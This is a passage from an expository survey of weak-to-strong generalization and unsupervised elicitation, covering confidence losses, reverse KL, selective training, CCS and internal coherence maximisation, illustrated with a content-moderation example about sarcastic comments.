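Items also affect one another, because training on one changes the parameters the model uses for all of them. Suppose the student cannot tell the disputed item, labelled 1, from nine others labelled 0. The average label is 0.1, so the student's prediction for all ten settles at 0.1 even if α is zero, and it still disagrees with the disputed label. A small weight on self-training can therefore still help, because the other items correct the odd label and self-training reduces the pressure to memorise it.

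In the moderation example, the other sarcastic comments don't help, because 80% of their labels are also "harmful". If the student starts out calling sarcastic comments harmless, their average target is 0.8 × (1 − α). The table compares this with a student that starts out wrongly calling ordinary harmful comments harmless. Both cases use a threshold of 0.5, a constant weight, and a student that gives the same prediction to all comments of the same kind.

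| Weight on self-training | Sarcasm, which the student first calls harmless | Ordinary harmful comments, which the student first calls harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Changes to "harmful" (wrong) | Changes to "harmful" (right) |
| 0.4 | Stays "harmless" (right) | Changes to "harmful" (right) |
| 0.5 | Stays "harmless" (right) | Stays "harmless" (wrong) |
| 0.75 | Stays "harmless" (right) | Stays "harmless" (wrong) |

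With a weight between 0.375 and 0.444, the learner labels both sarcastic and ordinary comments correctly, but only because the labellers happen to agree less about the sarcastic ones. The developer cannot find this range without an answer key.

Even when the student keeps the right answer, the wrong one would give it a lower loss. With a weight of 0.5, a student that settles on "harmless" for the sarcasm has an average loss of 0.67, while one that settles on "harmful" has 0.33. The first student stays at "harmless" because training moves in small steps, and a small step towards "harmful" would increase its loss. The student's answer when self-training takes effect therefore decides the outcome. Since α starts at zero, the labels may already have changed that answer by then. The method works on sarcasm only if the student learns the task faster than it learns the labellers' mistake.

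### Small models as stand-ins for people

Burns and colleagues wanted to know whether people could train models more capable than themselves. Because no such models were available, they used small models in place of people, in three steps:

1. They trained a small model on the correct answers to half of a dataset, and used its predictions on the other half as labels.
2. They trained a larger model on those labels.
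3. They trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could do.

They summarised each result as the performance gap recovered (PGR), the student's gain over its supervisor divided by the gain it would make if trained on ground truth:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 50%. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of zero.

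All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. They did three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language datasets covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. The second was finding the best move in chess puzzles. The third was predicting which of two chatbot answers a person preferred, which is called reward modelling.

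When Burns and colleagues trained students on the weak labels in the ordinary way, nearly all the students outperformed their supervisors. On the language datasets, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. In chess, students recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were similar in size. In reward modelling, they usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

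On the language datasets, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. But it did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and on some datasets it made little difference or hurt performance.

Other methods worked better on the other tasks. In chess, it helped to train a chain of models, each on labels from the next smaller one. In reward modelling, first training the student on the text of the chatbot conversations, without the preferences, raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues suggest that this makes the task more salient. A concept is more salient when a pretrained model more readily represents and uses it without being taught it.

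They also found that training a model on weak labels can make the right answer easier to extract from its internal values, even as its outputs copy some of the supervisor's mistakes. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take these values as input, on the correct answers. The probes were right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% after the model had been trained on weak labels. Training the whole model on the correct answers gave 82%.

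A high PGR does not show that the learner has corrected the kind of mistake its teachers share. In the moderation example, one labeller is right 83% of the time and a label-matching learner 90%, so the learner's PGR is 41%. On sarcasm alone, the labeller is right 20% of the time and the learner is never right, so its PGR is −25%. The reward modelling experiment used people's own preferences as the "ground truth", so it could test whether a learner overcomes a small model's mistakes but not whether it overcomes people's.

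Burns and colleagues also had the correct answers while developing their methods, and checked student models against them many times. To limit the resulting bias, they held out the largest model and about half of the language datasets until the end.

### Which mistakes the students copied

If a student agrees with its supervisor more often than the supervisor is right, the student must be copying some of the supervisor's mistakes. Students trained in the ordinary way did this on all three tasks. The confidence loss reduced agreement, mostly on items the supervisor got wrong. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had learned from.

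Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, which is surprising because larger students have more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller models may be hard for pretrained models to fit when training data is limited. Human errors might be easier to fit.

When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors, sometimes before it had seen every training example once. On the language datasets, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that peak required the correct answers. Stopping when the student agreed best with held-out weak labels still left the PGR about 10 points below its value at the peak. The confidence loss reduced this gap to about 5 points.

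Burns and colleagues then varied the kind of mistake while keeping the number the same. In one experiment, the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly and barely improved on its accuracy. When they instead flipped correct labels at random to produce the same error rate, the student was much more accurate than its labels, as Guan and colleagues' network was with randomly mislabelled digits.

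### What the student fails to copy

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under some conditions, a student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it fails to match the supervisor's labels. Let d(a, b) be the average squared difference between the outputs of a and b. Then

d(student, truth) ≤ d(supervisor, truth) − d(student, supervisor)

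They call the last term the misfit. The inequality requires four conditions:

- Training minimises squared error, as in predicting a number.
- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that if it can learn two functions, it can also learn any weighted average of them. This holds if training adjusts only the model's last linear layer.
- One of those functions is the truth.
- Training finds the function closest to the supervisor over all possible data.

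The proof is geometric. The student's possible functions can be pictured as a flat sheet, with the supervisor as a point above it. The student ends up directly below the supervisor, and the truth lies elsewhere on the sheet. The three points form a right-angled triangle, so by Pythagoras' theorem, the supervisor's squared distance from the truth equals the misfit plus the student's squared distance from the truth. If the sheet has edges, the angle at the student can be wider than a right angle, which makes the student's gain larger than the misfit. A second theorem by Charikar and colleagues allows for limited data and a student that can only come close to the truth, but it adds some error terms.

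The moderation labels can illustrate this. Treat the probability of a "harmful" label as the supervisor's output, which is 0.9 for ordinary harmful comments, 0.1 for ordinary harmless ones and 0.8 for sarcasm. The truth is 1, 0 and 0. The supervisor's squared error is 0.073, and the students do as follows:

| Student | Misfit | Squared error against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Can distinguish all three kinds of comment | 0 | 0.073 |
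| Cannot distinguish sarcasm from ordinary harmless comments | 0.040 | 0.033 |
| Cannot distinguish ordinary harmful from ordinary harmless comments | 0.144 | 0.289 |

The first student can reproduce the supervisor's labels perfectly, so it does not improve on them. The second student's error is lower than the supervisor's by exactly its misfit. The third has the largest misfit but is much worse than the supervisor, because it cannot represent the truth. A developer can measure misfit without an answer key, but needs to know whether the student can represent the truth before treating a large misfit as a sign of improvement.

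The theorem explains only the part of a student's improvement that comes from being unable to copy its supervisor. It doesn't cover a capable student that could copy its supervisor's mistakes but doesn't, which is the case the confidence loss is meant to produce.

### Reversing the divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and its value depends on which set comes first. With w_k as the supervisor's probability for category k and f_k as the student's, the two versions are

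forward KL = Σ_k w_k log(w_k / f_k)

reverse KL = Σ_k f_k log(f_k / w_k)

Training a student to match labels with cross-entropy minimises forward KL divergence. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, argue for reverse KL. Forward KL weights each category by the supervisor's probability, so it heavily penalises the student for neglecting any category to which the supervisor gives some probability. Reverse KL uses the student's own probabilities as weights instead, so the student can ignore the supervisor's less likely categories with little penalty.

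Reverse KL also pulls less on a student that is already confident. Suppose the supervisor gives a sarcastic comment an 80% chance of being harmful and the student gives it 1%. Under forward KL, the push on the student's underlying score is 0.8 − 0.01 = 0.79. Under reverse KL it is

f(1 − f) × [logit(w) − logit(f)] = 0.0099 × 5.98 = 0.06

where the logit is again the logarithm of the odds. The student therefore moves towards the label much more slowly.

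With enough training and capacity, though, the student reaches 80% either way, because both divergences are zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. With reverse KL, the student copies the supervisor less only while it is still learning or if it cannot match the supervisor exactly. A label of exactly 0 or 1 also makes the reverse KL penalty infinite unless the student agrees completely. Five moderators who all vote "harmful" would produce such a label, so the developer would have to soften it before training.

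Yao and colleagues proved a version of Charikar and colleagues' inequality for reverse KL, under similar conditions:

KL(truth, student) ≤ KL(truth, supervisor) − KL(student, supervisor)

They tested it on GPT-2 models trained to predict which of two chatbot answers was more helpful or more harmless. Reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12 combinations of models and tasks. In 10 of the 12, students trained with reverse losses at least matched their supervisors, so the guarantee failed in the other two. Yao and colleagues note that the guarantee's assumptions may not hold for complex models with limited training data.

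Yao and colleagues also tested reverse cross-entropy, which matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of 12 combinations. Without an added confidence term, this loss is lowest when the student puts all its probability on the category the supervisor rates most likely. If the labellers gave a sarcastic comment an 80% chance of being harmful, the student would learn to be certain that it is harmful. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the supervisor's most likely answers may amplify extreme noise and biases in the labels.

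### Choosing which labels to use

The confidence loss reinforces the student's answer on every item, whether or not the student knows the subject. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, instead train the student to estimate the probability that it knows the answer, P(IK) (for "I know"). They ask the student questions from another dataset with known answers, record which it gets right, and train it to predict this from the question. On the new task, if P(IK) is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

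Their student was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and they estimated P(IK) using ARC, a set of science questions. They reported these PGRs on three other datasets:

| Supervisor and task | Ordinary training | Confidence loss | Reverse KL | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, science questions (SciQ) | 46% | 61% | 48% | 65% |
| GPT-2, yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 4% | −11% | 6% | 15% |
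| GPT-2, common sense in reading (CosmosQA) | 21% | 27% | 31% | 35% |
| Qwen 1.8B, SciQ | 45% | 59% | 50% | 71% |
| Qwen 1.8B, BoolQ | 18% | 33% | 34% | 41% |
| Qwen 1.8B, CosmosQA | 21% | 21% | 31% | 45% |

The selective method did best every time, and reverse KL always beat ordinary training. The confidence loss was less dependable. With GPT-2 as the supervisor on BoolQ, the student trained with this loss was right 62.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for GPT-2 itself.

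The selective method still requires ground truth, although it can come from another task, so it matters whether the estimate of P(IK) transfers. Lang and colleagues trained the estimator on ARC and measured how well it ranked questions the model could answer above those it couldn't. A perfect ranking scores 100 and a random one 50. The estimator scored 89 on SciQ and about 80 on BoolQ and CosmosQA, but 64 on Winogrande, a harder test of common sense. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, it scored 48, slightly worse than chance. Lang and colleagues conclude that P(IK) generalises across tasks and difficulties, but the maths result is evidence against this for hard questions unlike those with known answers, where transfer matters most.

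Burns and colleagues had tried selecting labels by the supervisor's confidence instead, keeping only the most confident 5–20% in each category. This helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but stopped helping at around 70–80%. In the moderation example, this method would remove little of the sarcasm if labellers were as sure about it as about real abuse.

### Attempts to repeat the gains

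Researchers outside OpenAI, where Burns and colleagues did their work, have reproduced the basic effect more easily than the large improvements. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the experiments with Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B. Students consistently outperformed their supervisors across 21 language datasets, but changing the loss function mostly didn't help. Only a log-confidence loss showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

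In 2026, Anthropic used weak-to-strong training as a test problem for automated researchers built on its model Claude. To provide a human baseline, two of its staff spent seven days refining four of the most promising earlier methods. Anthropic reports that they recovered 23% of the performance gap between a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student. Burns and colleagues reported nearly 80%, but with different models that were much further apart in size. In those experiments, the confidence loss also helped most when the gap between the models was large. Even so, the newer result gives a developer little reason to expect an 80% recovery on a new task.

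### Whether the learner's belief is better than the label

With two categories, when the student disagrees with what label-matching would teach, exactly one of the two answers is right. Keeping the student's answers therefore improves accuracy only if the student is right in more than half of these disagreements, which can't be determined from its overall accuracy alone.

For example, a label-matching learner gets 900 of the 1,000 comments in the moderation example right. Suppose a student rightly calls 70 of the sarcastic comments harmless but is wrong about 40 ordinary ones. Keeping all its answers gives 930 correct. If it is wrong about 100 ordinary comments instead, keeping them gives 870. The developer sees 110 disagreements with the labels in the first case and 170 in the second, but can't tell from either count whether the student or the labels are right more often.

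Some evidence suggests that a pretrained model can be more accurate than the labels it is trained on. In chess, training on labels from much weaker supervisors made some students worse at the puzzles than they were with no puzzle training. Methods that search for answers without using any labels take this idea further. On BoolQ, however, encouraging the student's confidence left it less accurate than its supervisor.

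Self-training also removes a useful warning sign. One student in the earlier table wrongly calls ordinary harmful comments harmless. With a weight of 0.75, its predicted probability of harm settles at about 0.23 for these comments and 0.20 for the sarcasm it is right about. It ends up about equally confident in both answers, and more training will not change that. If the developer uses its answers as labels for another model, that model will learn the mistake, and the labels will not show that people disagreed.

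In the worst case, the student collapses into giving one answer to everything. Suppose it starts by calling every comment harmless, and self-training has a constant weight of 0.5 and a fixed threshold of 0.5. For ordinary harmful comments, the average target is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which is below the threshold, so the student keeps calling them harmless even though 90% of their labels are "harmful". Burns and colleagues increase the weight gradually, which makes collapse less likely because the student learns from the labels first. Their threshold also prevents collapse by setting half of the hardened predictions in each batch to 1.

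Forcing an even split only makes sense when the categories are equally common. Burns and colleagues balanced their language datasets so that the categories were roughly equal, and reported that confidence losses worked poorly when the categories were very unequal or when they left out the balancing step. For other datasets, they recommend estimating the right split from the supervisor's predictions. In the moderation example, 53% of labels are "harmful" but only 45% of comments are, so a threshold based on this estimate would reintroduce the labellers' shared error and make self-training treat at least 80 harmless comments as harmful.

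Burns and colleagues also caution that their experiments may make the problem look easier than it is. Their students had learned from human writing, which probably included questions much like those in the tests, so the right answers may have been unusually easy to draw out. They checked this with image models that had never been trained on category labels. A supervisor with 56.6% accuracy trained a student to 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%. Students can therefore improve on their supervisors without this advantage, though the PGR was only about 42%.

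Their other concern is more serious for anyone using human labels. Little in a language model's training rewards predicting a smaller model's mistakes, but the model has learned from an enormous amount of text that contains people's misunderstandings. It may therefore easily become what Christiano and colleagues call a human simulator, and the confidence loss would then reinforce the labellers' mistakes.

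Burns and colleagues tested an extreme version of this by adding a sentence with the supervisor's answer to every question, so that the student could easily copy it. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. Results with the confidence loss varied so much between tasks that the 4.6% average was not clearly above zero, although the loss still produced real gains on several tasks.

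## Searching for the most coherent set of labels

A developer who trusts a pretrained model over the labellers could discard the human labels and have the model label the comments. Asking it for one label at a time works badly. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, using Llama models that had learned only to predict text. The models were right about 60% of the time on claims involving common misconceptions, 50% on which of two chatbot answers people preferred, and 48% on whether a maths solution was correct.

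Another option is to search for the most coherent set of labels, meaning the set that fits together best. Coherent labels are logically consistent, so a statement and its negation are not both labelled true. They also tend to follow one concept, so a model that has seen most of them can predict the rest.

### Statements and their negations

An early method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on logic alone. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, apply it to a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a text. Each question becomes two texts, such as "Is this comment harmful? Yes" (x⁺) and "Is this comment harmful? No" (x⁻). A probe then converts the activations for each text into a probability p that the text is true. The loss for the pair is

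L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything. If the probe gives the two texts 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 0.01. If it gives both 0.5, the loss is 0.25, and if it gives both 0.9, the loss is 1.45. Training adjusts only the probe, not the language model, to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

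A probe could also reach a loss of zero by detecting whether the text ends in "Yes". To prevent this, CCS first subtracts the average activations of the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts.

Across ten varied language datasets, CCS was more accurate than asking the model directly. However, the loss is the same whether the probe gives 0.9 to the true text and 0.1 to the false one or the reverse, so it can't show which end of the scale means "true". Researchers usually report whichever direction is more accurate, but they need some correct answers to find out which one that is.

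The larger problem is that truth is not the only thing that obeys this logic. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features do too. Take any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a banana, and let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has a loss of

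[h − h]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

By this measure, a probe that answers "yes" to every question about bananas is perfect.

This argument allows the probe to be any function, while CCS uses a simple linear one, so it doesn't show what CCS will find in practice. Farquhar and colleagues tested that with experiments. When a prompt mentioned a character's opinion, CCS could sort statements by whether they agreed with the character. Irrelevant words added to the text could mislead it in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that such methods seem to find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations.

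### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen and colleagues tried to overcome this problem with internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which also asks how well the model can predict each label from the others. They call this mutual predictability. For a set D of examples x_i with labels y_i, it is

P(D) = Σ_i log P(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled examples)

To get each probability, they put the other labelled examples in the model's prompt. The score for the whole set is

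U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

where I(D) counts the contradictions between labels and α is a weight, usually 50. The rules for contradictions are simple. Two different answers to a maths problem cannot both be right, and if answer A is better than answer B, then B is not better than A. Without such rules the search can give every example the same label, because a long run of "true" is easy to continue.

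Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements much like these:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

Labelling 1 and 2 both true would be a contradiction, as would labelling 3 and 4 both true. To work out scores, we also need the model's probabilities. Suppose the model assumes the labeller has an 80% chance of using "harmless" in the ordinary sense and a 20% chance of using it to mean the opposite, and makes mistakes on 10% of labels in either case.

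| Statements labelled true | Probability of each label, given the other three | Mutual predictability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 0.90 for all four | −0.42 | −21 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.12, 0.12 | −6.34 | −317 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.90 for all four | −0.44 | −22 |

The labelling that favours both honesty and cheating scores badly because each half of its labels is evidence against the other half. But the labelling that gets everything backwards scores almost as well as the correct one. From three backwards labels, the model can infer that the labeller has the word backwards, which makes the fourth easy to predict. The model's initial preference for the ordinary meaning hardly affects the score, and would matter even less with hundreds of labels. In this toy case, then, mutual predictability shows whether the labels follow one concept that the model recognises, but gives little evidence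 about which concept it is.

### The search

A thousand comments with two possible labels have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings, far too many to score. ICM builds one up step by step instead:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick an example, which may already have a label. Unlabelled examples with a logical link to labelled ones get a higher chance, for instance 100 times higher.
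3. Give it the label that the model considers most likely in light of all the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, compare the consistent ways of labelling the two examples involved and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if the total score has gone up. If it has gone down by an amount Δ, keep the change with probability exp(−Δ/T).
6. Lower T and return to step 2.

The temperature, T, starts at 10 and falls slowly. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the start but only about 1% after 2,000 steps. The search can therefore escape from a poor set of labels early on, but later it accepts few changes that aren't improvements.

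Fixing contradictions before comparing scores lets one correct label overturn several wrong ones that agree with each other. Wen and colleagues found that the score's penalty for contradictions left many of them in place. This is unsurprising, because with α at 50 a contradiction lowers the score about as much as a 4% fall in the probability of one label.

The search usually needs two to four steps per example. The developer can then train the model on the resulting labels or put them in a prompt as examples.

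Real models seem to resist backwards labels better than the toy model. Wen and colleagues started one search with labels that were all wrong, and the final accuracy fell only moderately.

### Comparison with ground truth and crowd labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks. TruthfulQA contains true and false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. GSM8K contains school maths problems, with solutions written by language models. Alpaca contains pairs of chatbot answers, and the task is to say which is more helpful and harmless. The last task is to tell which of two blog posts a man wrote.

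| Test accuracy | ICM labels | Ground-truth labels | Crowd labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | – |

The model's own labels were thus nearly as useful as the correct ones. Wen and colleagues write that they first thought the results were too good to be true. They reran the experiments from a copy of the data without any labels, and one of the researchers independently repeated the work with different code and a different model. They couldn't check whether Llama had seen the test questions during pretraining, but it had poor accuracy when asked directly, which suggests that it had not simply memorised the answers.

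In the Alpaca experiment, the crowd labels used for training came from one person per example, while the reference answers for the test were a majority vote of four people. The result therefore shows that ICM predicted the majority's preference better than a model trained on individual opinions did. It looks like the most relevant result for a developer with fallible labels, but it is no evidence that ICM could correct the majority.

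The blog task is more informative because the answers don't depend on anyone's judgement. Five people answered correctly about 60% of the time, well below the 80% that ICM reached. The result on TruthfulQA is also encouraging, since many people get its questions wrong.

Wen and colleagues also used ICM on a much larger scale, to label 5,000 pairs of answers. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. To fit longer texts, they measured mutual predictability by training models on some of the labels and having them predict the rest. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. However, the scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so they don't show which assistant was right where people would be mistaken.

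The results for the reward models are less favourable. With 5,000 examples each, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on labels from the search. It reached 66% accuracy on two hard test sets where most of the reward models were close to guessing. The human labels evidently contained information that the model didn't already have, which no search for coherence could have supplied.

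### Coherence as compression

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, set out to explain why a model can improve without outside feedback. They put the questions in order and define the coherence of a set of answers π as

χ(π) = Σ_n log₂ P(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1)

If the order makes no difference, this is the logarithm of the joint probability of all the answers. ICM's score instead uses the probability of each label given all the others, not just the earlier ones. In the toy case, the correct labelling has a joint probability of 0.52 and the backwards one 0.13. Measuring coherence by joint probability therefore keeps the model's four-to-one preference for the ordinary meaning, which ICM's score almost loses.

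The definition also links coherence to compression. An ideal code uses about −log₂ P bits to record something with probability P, so the correct labelling takes 0.9 bits, the backwards one 2.9, and the mixed one 6.9. The most coherent labelling is therefore the one with the shortest description under the pretrained model. In Mindermann and Armstrong's argument about simplicity, description lengths depended on a programming language instead.

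Qiu, Ismail and colleagues use this link to prove two main results. Both assume that the developer has correct answers to N randomly chosen questions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every possible set of answers π satisfies

|accuracy on all questions − accuracy on the N| ≤ √((−2χ(π) + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

Few descriptions are short, so it is unlikely that any of the short ones matches the known answers by luck. If the answers take 100 bits to describe and we accept a 5% risk of failure, the gap is at most 32 percentage points with 1,000 known answers and 10 points with 10,000.

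Qiu, Ismail and colleagues also derive a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. The bound is highest when the prior (the model that sets the probabilities) is as close as possible to the distribution that generates the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained language model is the closest approximation available in practice.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a method with the best lower bound may still do worse than others on typical problems, and they didn't compare this one with any. The theorems also don't cover a developer who has no correct answers at all. For that case, the researchers conjecture that maximising coherence alone can have the same effect, because the prior already reflects the data the model learned from, but they give only a heuristic argument for this.

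The step from "closest to the data" to "closest to the truth" also needs an assumption, because a pretrained model approximates what people write, including the mistakes they share. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues consider the objection that the search might find a coherent conspiracy theory. They reply that such a theory would score poorly because it would conflict with much of what the model has learned. This seems right for conspiracy theories, which contradict a large body of writing, but the misreading of sarcasm contradicts very little. The researchers acknowledge that the prior may not single out one best set of answers.

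The experiments are preliminary. In one, a Llama model with a billion parameters answered 100 maths problems, then repeatedly revised each answer in light of the others. Its accuracy on these problems rose from 25% to 36% after 40 rounds, and its accuracy on separate problems rose from roughly 30% to 40%. The average run peaked at 46% partway through, but only someone with the correct answers could have known to stop there. After many rounds, the text sometimes became unnatural, which may be a sign that the model was optimising too hard for coherence.

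### Coherent moral judgements

For moral questions, even the reference answers come from human judgement. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to samples from two collections. Norm Bank has about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements on everyday situations, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. ETHICS has scenarios that paid workers wrote and others checked, plus longer ones from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The compilers of ETHICS set thresholds for agreement, such as four people in five, and discarded ambiguous cases.

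On Norm Bank, ICM's labels agreed with the reference answers at least 81% of the time for all four models tested. This was more often than the chatbot versions of those models managed, and matched or exceeded training on human labels. Results on ETHICS varied by the kind of question:

| Agreement with the reference answers | Llama 3.1 8B, asked directly | Llama 3.1 8B, with ICM | Mistral 7B, asked directly | Mistral 7B, with ICM |
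|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an act was clearly wrong | 65% | 86% | 67% | 96% |
| Which of two experiences is more pleasant | 52% | 60% | 49% | 60% |

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have latent moral reasoning abilities. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a model can reconstruct widely shared moral opinions without seeing any labels. If ICM had corrected a moral mistake that most people make, its measured accuracy would have fallen.

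A third test partly avoids this by using a written principle, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, as the reference instead of a poll. It combines 38 statements about rights with 213 groups of people, and counts an error when a model denies that a group has one of the rights. The average error rate was 12.0% for the pretrained models, 9.9% for the chatbots and 4.1% with ICM. Applying the same principle to everyone is a good test of coherence. But some of the statements are ambiguous, so a model that denies North Koreans have the right to leave their country may be describing the law there.

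Searching for coherent labels can only help if the model's judgements are consistent to begin with. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested models' consistency on four dilemmas, such as whether to tell a dying woman with dementia that her husband is at the shops when he died five years ago. For each dilemma they wrote three prompts appealing to duties, three to outcomes and three to character. They translated the models' answers into logical formulas and looked for contradictions between answers to prompts of the same kind.

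Nokhiz and colleagues report contradiction rates of up to 78%, reached in the dementia case with appeals to duty, where seven of nine pairs of answers conflicted. Their results add up to 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or about 18%. Some of these were slight. In one pair, the first answer made the rightness of the lie depend on motives and consequences, and the second on weighing honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as a conflict, though the two answers seem compatible.

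The models were also small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the most capable systems of 2026. But ICM's experiments mostly used models of a similar size or somewhat larger. If the wording of a case can change a model's verdict, a search for coherence might produce labels that depend on the wording.

### Which coherent labelling wins

We can label the comments in the moderation example coherently in at least two ways. The sarcasm is labelled harmless if the labels track what is harmful, but harmful if they track what raters would call harmful. Neither set of labels contains a contradiction, and a model that understands both concepts can predict either set.

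The choice therefore depends on which concept is more salient to the model. Suppose that, once it has seen the other 999 labels, the model gives each label a probability of 0.95 when they follow real harm and 0.97 when they follow raters' opinions. The second labelling then has the higher mutual predictability, by

1,000 × log(0.97/0.95) = 20.8

Coherence as Qiu, Ismail and colleagues define it also includes the model's prior probability for each concept. But even if the model initially assigned real harm a million times the probability of the other concept, this would add only log(1,000,000), or 13.8, to real harm's score. With enough comments, the concept that the model applies more confidently still scores higher.

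Christiano and colleagues' human simulator is a model that has learned the raters' concept. Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it simulates would know.

The results on TruthfulQA and the blog posts suggest that ICM doesn't always settle on the wrong concept. Labelling by "what people would say" would have been coherent in both cases, but ICM found labels much closer to the truth. However, a model has probably also read corrections of popular misconceptions. It would have less evidence against a mistake that few writers have noticed.

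Wen and colleagues also built a task to show where ICM fails. They had a language model write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and stipulated that this poem was always the better one. The model had to judge which poem was better without knowing the rule, and ICM did no better than guessing. No method without labels could have discovered such an arbitrary preference, but a developer could have described it in the prompt.

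Describing the task doesn't always work, however. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used political statements labelled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's labels followed leaning. When it asked about accuracy, almost every method's labels still followed leaning more closely than accuracy. Similarly, when prompts asked whether news comments were sexually explicit, most methods' labels matched toxicity at least as well as they matched explicitness.

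Another test added a distraction to pairs of maths solutions. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The distraction that lowered accuracy most was also the one most like a labeller's opinion.

Canavan and colleagues used a method that needs less compute instead of ICM. It repeatedly relabels examples with the model's previous labels in the prompt, and earlier work had found it about as accurate as ICM. This method was the exception in the test on sexually explicit comments, but it failed on the political statements.

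They also found two problems that standard test sets hide:

- **Rare categories.** Real datasets may contain very few harmful items. When at least 99% of the examples used for training were safe computer commands, no method that learned from them had an AUC above 0.75 at detecting malicious ones.
- **Questions without an answer.** On a mixture of maths problems and political opinions, the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths. A developer could not use their confidence to find questions on which people differ without anyone being mistaken.

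Canavan and colleagues tested two kinds of fix. One combines many probes, up to 256, in the hope that some follow the right concept. The other adds an easy task with known answers, such as comparing two numbers, to steer the search towards truth. Combinations of probes did better on the political statements. A probe trained only on the easy task reached an AUC of 0.87 on the malicious commands with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model. None of the fixes worked reliably, and without ground truth a developer wouldn't notice when one failed.

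In the moderation example, easy comments with correct labels would help exclude concepts such as political leaning or punctuation. But as with trusted labels in peer prediction, some of these comments would have to be sarcastic to exclude the raters' misreading of sarcasm.

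## Treating the feedback and its meaning as open to revision

Most of the methods so far fix in advance what a label is evidence of. The Dawid-Skene model, for example, treats it as a noisy report of the true category, so fitting the model can't show that moderators who chose "harmful" were reporting something else, such as whether a comment sounded hostile. Lang and Forré's method can account for this, but only if someone first describes what the evaluators believe.

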